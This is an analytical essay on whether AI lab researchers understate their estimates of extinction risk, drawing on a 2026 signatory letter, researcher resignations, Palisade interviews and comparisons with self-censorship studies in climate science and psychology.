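Some signatories wanted to show colleagues how many of them agreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that people at different labs, in China as well as the United States, could start to coordinate once they saw that everyone else also wanted to slow down. An anonymous signature serves this purpose nearly as well as a named one, because readers can still count it. Colleagues who had underestimated support for slowing down could see from the letter that they had, but they would learn much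 less about how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

### Before and after leaving a lab

If employers' rules or colleagues' opinions keep researchers quiet, their statements should become stronger after they leave. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, is the best-known example. But Lichtenberg recalls that Hinton also told The New York Times he had stopped believing that general AI was decades away. Leaving Google and changing his mind would each have made him sound more alarmed.

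Three people who left in autumn 2026 had signed the July letter by name while they were still employees, which makes some comparison possible.

| Person | Employer in July | What they said on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic are "gambling with our lives" |
| Robert O'Callahan | Google | AI is already progressing too fast |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | OpenAI's "culture is broken" |

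All three sounded harsher after they left, but a letter that more than a thousand people have to agree on can't contain an accusation against one company. None of the three had given a probability either. O'Callahan's two statements are consistent, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast would want tools to slow it down. *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) reports that Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its products. His remark about culture criticizes his employer, which may be exactly what employees avoid doing while they are still paid. The remark is little evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

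Coxon's case is similar. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also said "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. A current employee could have found these comments about how colleagues think awkward to make, even in a lab that freely discusses extinction.

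Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 for a different reason: its contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He also said that people known inside Google for caring about AI ethics had largely failed to act. If that is accurate, some of Google's staff were hiding their views on military contracts, but their estimates of extinction risk might have been candid.

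After leaving Google DeepMind, Turner gave Shapira a p(doom) of 25% in a podcast interview, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He had come up through the rationalist community and been one of LessWrong's most highly rated users before he quit the site. He thinks technical alignment work is going better than expected, and has published his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His estimate was still fairly high after he had left both a frontier lab and the main forum of safety circles. He still had an audience in Shapira, who thinks doom is likely, but he argued with him for an hour.

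Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI years earlier, joined its board and safety committee on 9 September 2026. According to Axios, he wrote that week that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He sounded more urgent than in his 2023 estimates just as he took on a formal role at a lab. If joining a lab always made people sound calmer, one would expect the opposite, though a director has more freedom than an employee.

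People who left a lab and criticized it publicly have sometimes kept working in the industry. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own. The July list includes a Jan Leike and a William Saunders, both at Anthropic. A young researcher could take some comfort from this, but Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, so the company had little reason to hold criticism of OpenAI against anyone. A critic of Anthropic might find OpenAI less welcoming.

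### The Palisade interviews

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on a website called From Inside. They spoke on the record about the risk from superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that a superintelligence would be about as powerful as a god and that probably nobody would control it.

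Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. Smartmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety staff are overrepresented. At that point, Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon, and its stated mission is to help people avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". A lab researcher who thought the subject was silly would have been unlikely to be invited or to accept.

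Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, was the only interviewee who had worked for Anthropic. No current Anthropic employee appeared in the first twelve videos, although three had backed Coxon on social media. Employees may need permission for an interview with an outside organisation but not for a personal post, which would fit thezvi's claim that Anthropic's staff sometimes lack such permission. Or Palisade may have interviewed current Anthropic employees but not yet published the videos.

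Mary Phuong, a current Google researcher, told viewers that they should certainly distrust what she said because the lab pays her. Employees rarely say this on camera, and she did not try to prove her sincerity. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls her remark the most honest answer to the suspicion that the warnings are marketing.

AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* is a rare anonymous source to compare with researchers' public statements. It summarises the views of an associate professor of computer science who works on the alignment team of a major lab. This researcher gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. Colleagues could probably guess who the researcher is, because few people hold both jobs.

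| Speaker | Position | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Current, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Current, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction, no date given |
| Alex Turner | Former, Google DeepMind | 25% | "P(doom)" |
| Geoffrey Irving | Former, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, no date given |
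| Anonymous alignment researcher | Current, major lab | 25% | Human extinction by 2100 |
| The same researcher | Current, major lab | 85% | Permanent disempowerment by 2100 |

The two current employees who gave their names stated minimums, "more than 10%" and "at least 10%", while the two former employees each gave a single figure. The former employees' figures are higher, but that doesn't show that they think the risk is greater. Somebody who privately believes 50% could truthfully state either minimum, so Nanda and Irving might agree exactly.

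A researcher who still works at a lab has reasons to give a minimum. It is high enough to satisfy worried friends, and sceptical colleagues can't easily call it an exaggeration. But a minimum is also a natural way to express real uncertainty, and four people are too few to establish a pattern.

The anonymous researcher's two figures are further apart than either Nanda's or Irving's two, so a reporter who asked only about extinction would miss most of what worried the researcher.

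Irving's career also makes his 50% hard to interpret. After leaving the labs, he became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, so by the time he gave the interview he had seen years of further evidence and had a different employer. He is now very critical of lab leaders. In an interview with Tom Reed, he said that fewer than ten people could probably agree to slow AI down, but that no lab chief executive wants to hear the argument for acting alone. An estimate from his time at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether leaving changed his view of the risk or only his willingness to criticise his former bosses.

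### Separating departure from selection and new evidence

Worried people may be more likely to leave, which would make former employees sound more alarmed than current ones even if everyone said what they believed. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 60 put the risk at 2%, 30 at 10% and 10 at 50%. If one of the 60, three of the 30 and five of the 10 leave, the average estimate is about 31% among those who left and 7% among those who stayed. Coxon, O'Callahan and Kokotajlo all left at least partly because of the risks, so this explanation applies to some of the people journalists quote.

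Some researchers with a high estimate stay. Nanda told Palisade that he would quit if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, so worry may be a reason to stay. This weakens the selection effect, particularly among safety staff. The effect should be stronger among people like Coxon and O'Callahan, whose work made AI more capable or cheaper to run.

New evidence could explain much of the change in tone during 2026. Several people who signed the July letter said they had been surprised. Matthew Rahtz of Google called the recent pace of progress "a shock", even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month. At the 2025 Curve, people generally thought self-improving AI was still some way off, "possibly just a few years, possibly much longer". A year later,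 they expected superintelligence uncomfortably soon.

But Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts argued the incidents so far called for tighter oversight, not panic. One researcher could look at the Hugging Face break-in and conclude that a company needs better security, while her colleague concludes that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. If she speaks mildly and he sounds alarmed, both may be sincere.

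The idea that employers' rules keep researchers quiet is most plausible for Hinton, who gave that explanation himself, and for criticism of a particular company. The rules don't explain why Hubinger could publicly put the chance of extinction above 10% while working at Anthropic, or why Gao could write about a deadly race while working at OpenAI. The rules, or the habits that come with the job, seem to restrict what researchers say about their employers more than what they say about extinction.

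A better test would follow the same people over time and compare those who leave with those who stay. Suppose both groups publicly put the risk at 10% on average in July, and by December the leavers say 20% and the stayers say 15%. The summer's events could account for five points of the rise in each group, and leaving would account for the leavers' other five. This inference holds only if the events alarmed both groups equally. If the leavers quit because the Hugging Face break-in frightened them more, some of their extra five points would also reflect real fear.

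The July list would be a good starting point for a survey because it gives the names and employers of 867 people and predates the wave of resignations. A survey team could ask them all for the probability of human extinction by 2100, first in confidence and then for publication, and repeat the questions each year. When someone left their job, the team could see whether their confidential estimate had changed or only their public one.

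## Self-censorship measured in other sciences

Climate scientists argued about private alarm and public caution decades before AI researchers did. In the late 1980s James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told the US Congress that strong man-made warming had begun. At a conference soon afterwards, some of his colleagues told a journalist that in a "secret ballot" most people there would say the warming was probably real. It bothered them that Hansen was "telling congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint about AI executives in 2026. But climate scientists make forecasts that people can check, so their critics have had more than anecdotes as evidence.

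### Hansen's "scientific reticence"

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) describes testifying in a lawsuit car makers brought against California's air regulator. He had claimed that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The car makers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't think of one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern among glaciologists in conversations and emails.

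Hansen blamed professional rewards for scientists' caution. In 1978 John Mercer had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people saw the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than him, and he thought cautious scientists got research money more easily. After Hansen published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper.

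Hansen's colleagues may also have disagreed with him. He suggested that the ice sheets might add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount might double every decade, which comes to about five metres this century. He admitted that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling time. A glaciologist could be deeply worried and still think five metres was too high, or refuse to give a figure. Hansen also conceded that he didn't see how to prove that reticence existed.

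### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) takes a more objective approach by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If scientists are afraid of looking alarmist, their forecasts should turn out too mild more often than too dramatic. The paper reviews earlier comparisons for forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and adds some other cases.

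| Forecast | What happened | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2001: sea level rises by less than 2 mm a year | It rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Climate models in the IPCC's 2007 report: Arctic summer sea ice shrinks | It shrank much faster | Too mild |
| IPCC's first report: temperature and sea level | Both rose less than forecast | Too high |
| IPCC's next three reports: temperature | About as forecast, taking the three together | About right |
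| NASA, February 1992: a major Arctic ozone hole could form that spring | None formed | Too dramatic |

Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists err "on the side of least drama". The table supports this only moderately, because the comparisons share much of their data, the later temperature forecasts were about right, and the first report's forecasts were too high on both measures. Brysse and colleagues also concede that if the climate responds at an accelerating rate, forecasts could lag behind it even without bias.

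Forecasters can also sincerely believe forecasts that turn out too low. According to Hansen, the ice-sheet models of the time left out important physics, so a scientist who trusted them would have predicted too little. The table therefore can't show that anyone held back a private view.

The interviews in the same paper come closer to showing self-censorship. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". He attributed this to a fear of crying wolf. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, also thought the reports had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

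Other insiders defended the cautious numbers. The IPCC's 2007 report forecast a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the scientists who wrote it didn't trust the available models. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the report's writers told interviewers that leaving out the acceleration had been the best judgement possible at the time. The report stated the omission openly, but many readers took the range as a complete forecast. A lab researcher who mentions only the risks she can defend rigorously could mislead people in the same way.

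### Where the caution comes from

NASA's warning of an Arctic ozone hole shows how scientists can damage their reputations by raising an alarm. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole formed. A *Washington Times* editorial accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another government agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011 an Arctic ozone hole did form, comparable to the Antarctic holes of some years.

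Brysse and colleagues think scientists would lean towards caution even without such attacks, because their profession values restraint and distrusts emotion. In their best example, some geologists in the 1980s and 1990s resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed off the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry or political party cared about the answer. This resembles Enrico Fermi's habit of playing down a 10% chance.

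Attacks may also change how scientists think. In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists have absorbed some of the sceptics' arguments even while rebutting them. According to the University of Bristol's *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, the result is that scientists "overstate uncertainty and under-communicate knowledge". The paper proposes three causes:

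- Stereotype threat is the fear of confirming a stereotype about one's group. A scientist who is tired of hearing that her field is alarmist may play down a worrying result.
- Pluralistic ignorance could arise because the sceptics are so loud.
- The third-person effect is people's tendency to think that propaganda sways others more than themselves. A scientist may make concessions to an argument because she assumes the public has accepted it.

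The paper's case study is how scientists interpreted temperature trends over the previous 15 years. One case can't establish what they would have said if the sceptics had kept quiet. In Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, climate scientists disagreed about the paper. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University said that the results "strike a chord with me", while Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office criticised the paper at length.

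In *Seepage* (Shaping Tomorrow's World), Lewandowsky also argues that greater uncertainty about the climate should make people worry more. When AI lab researchers tell reporters that "nobody really knows," they usually sound reassuring, but by Lewandowsky's argument that answer shouldn't reassure people.

### How far the climate evidence applies to AI

Brysse and colleagues suspect that scientists are more cautious in groups than alone, because a group has to agree on its wording. The AI letter of July 2026 is consistent with this, because some signatories' own comments were much blunter. A joint statement by lab researchers may therefore be weaker than the signatories' own views.

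Comparing forecasts with outcomes would be much harder for AI risk. Satellites measure sea level continuously, and climate scientists broadly agree on the physics behind its rise. AI researchers have no settled method for estimating the chance of extinction, and survival would be consistent with either a 1% or a 50% risk. Somebody could check researchers' forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year, but researchers who underestimate progress may just be bad at forecasting rather than censoring themselves.

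Lab researchers also face pressure from more directions than climate scientists do. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough, as conservatives had attacked NASA. They argue that outside criticism and scientists' own values both push towards caution. For a lab researcher with friends in safety circles, the two can conflict, because those friends may already think she says too little.

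AI lab researchers often work for the companies whose products they are warning about. Ben Santer, by contrast, didn't work for the fossil fuel industry, which vilified him after the IPCC's 1995 report attributed global warming to human activity in a chapter on which he was lead author.

### Research that scientists avoid

Scientists can also protect their reputations by avoiding a subject. After 10 pilot interviews, Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) interviewed 41 researchers in depth for *Forbidden Knowledge*. The researchers came from prestigious US departments in seven fields, according to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*, and HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* lists computer science among them.

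Half of the scientists questioned felt constrained by formal limits, such as the ban on federal funding for most research on embryonic stem cells, and even more felt constrained by unspoken rules, CBS News reported. Several avoided experiments on dogs and other higher mammals because they feared animal-rights activists, and one wanted to "lunatic-proof" their life as much as possible.

Merz said the study wasn't designed to measure how common such constraints are, and that it is hard to know "what's not being done". In a longer paper, also called *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) describe forbidden knowledge as knowledge that people consider "too sensitive, dangerous, or taboo to produce". Jokes about killer robots may have put machine-learning researchers off AI safety in the same way.

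In 2005 and 2006, Kempner surveyed 82 researchers whose grants had drawn political criticism. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics, according to *The chilling effect*. The words included "gay", "AIDS" and "needle exchange". Four people had changed jobs, including one who moved abroad for "a more supportive science environment", as quoted in Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?*

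About 10% said the controversy had made them more determined to finish and publicise their research. In the earlier model of a researcher with two audiences, these people give their critics a negative weight. Far more researchers became more careful. But being more careful may only mean changing the wording, since someone who removes "needle exchange" from an application may still do exactly the same research.

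### Fear and disapproval among psychologists

The most detailed numbers come from Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. They first asked 41 scholars which conclusions were taboo in the social sciences and drew up a list of ten. One was that genes explain a non-trivial part of racial differences in intelligence test scores. In late 2021 they sent an anonymous survey to 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading US universities, and 470 answered at least part of it.

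The professors rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how much risk they would run by openly sharing their views on the ten conclusions and how much they would support various actions against a scholar who gave a genetic or evolutionary explanation for certain differences between races or sexes.

| Consequence | Average risk to oneself | Average support for doing it to the scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
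| Ostracism | 55 | 15 |
| Insulting labels | 53 | 10 |
| Damage to career, or refusal to hire or promote | 45 | 15 |
| Being fired | 18 | 6 |

The professors may have misjudged one another and feared a punishment that hardly anyone wanted to inflict. Clark and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it, since they never asked the professors to guess their colleagues' answers. They also suggest that a small, vocal minority could justify the fear, and the survey asked about ostracism by "some peers". If one colleague in ten would ostracise somebody for a taboo opinion, a professor with 20 colleagues would have an 88% chance of working with at least one such person.

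Academics face some real danger of being punished for their work. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which 4% to 11% of US faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research. It also cites surveys in which 9% to 25% of academics and 43% of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings.

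Professors who thought a taboo conclusion was true were generally more reluctant to share their views on it. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, which professors were more reluctant to discuss if they thought it was false. Someone who judged the field by its conference discussions would therefore underestimate how many professors believed the other conclusions.

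Job security made no detectable difference to self-censorship. Professors with tenure, who are very hard to fire, scored 40.0, and those without it scored 40.6. Tenure doesn't protect anyone from ostracism or insults, which worried the professors more than losing their jobs. A rich, senior lab researcher may also care what her friends think. Only about 10% of the invited professors answered, and the most frightened may have distrusted even an anonymous survey.

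### Does speaking out damage a scientist's credibility?

John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested this directly in the summer of 2014. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. They varied the message of the post across six levels of advocacy and asked people how credible they found him. A co-author describes the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

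People found Wilson about equally credible whether he described new evidence, discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action on climate change or argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. The team thought people might be reacting to the particular policy and not to advocacy itself. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

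This is good evidence that the American public doesn't automatically distrust a scientist who takes a position, but the experiment could have missed a small penalty. With about 200 people for each version of the post, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The team also didn't test opinion articles, rallies or openly partisan statements. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the study but warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

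Wilson's readers were also members of the public, who couldn't review his papers or offer him a job. Kotcher told Eos that scientific institutions put "a lot of normative pressure" on their members to avoid anything resembling advocacy. A scientist who advocates could therefore lose her colleagues' respect even if the public still trusts her.

A version for AI could show people a post by a fictional researcher who puts the risk of human extinction at 1%, 10% or 50%, and describe her at random as a professor or as an employee of a frontier lab. If the suspicion that labs' warnings are marketing affects how people judge her, she should lose more credibility for the same 10% estimate when she is described as a lab employee. The team should run the experiment on machine-learning researchers as well as the public, and ask the researchers whether they would hire her. It could also ask lab staff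 beforehand to predict the results. If they predicted a much larger penalty than their colleagues imposed, that would demonstrate the kind of overestimate that Clark's survey could only suggest. With 200 people for each of the six combinations of estimate and job, the team would need 1,200 researchers, fewer than answered AI Impacts' latest survey.
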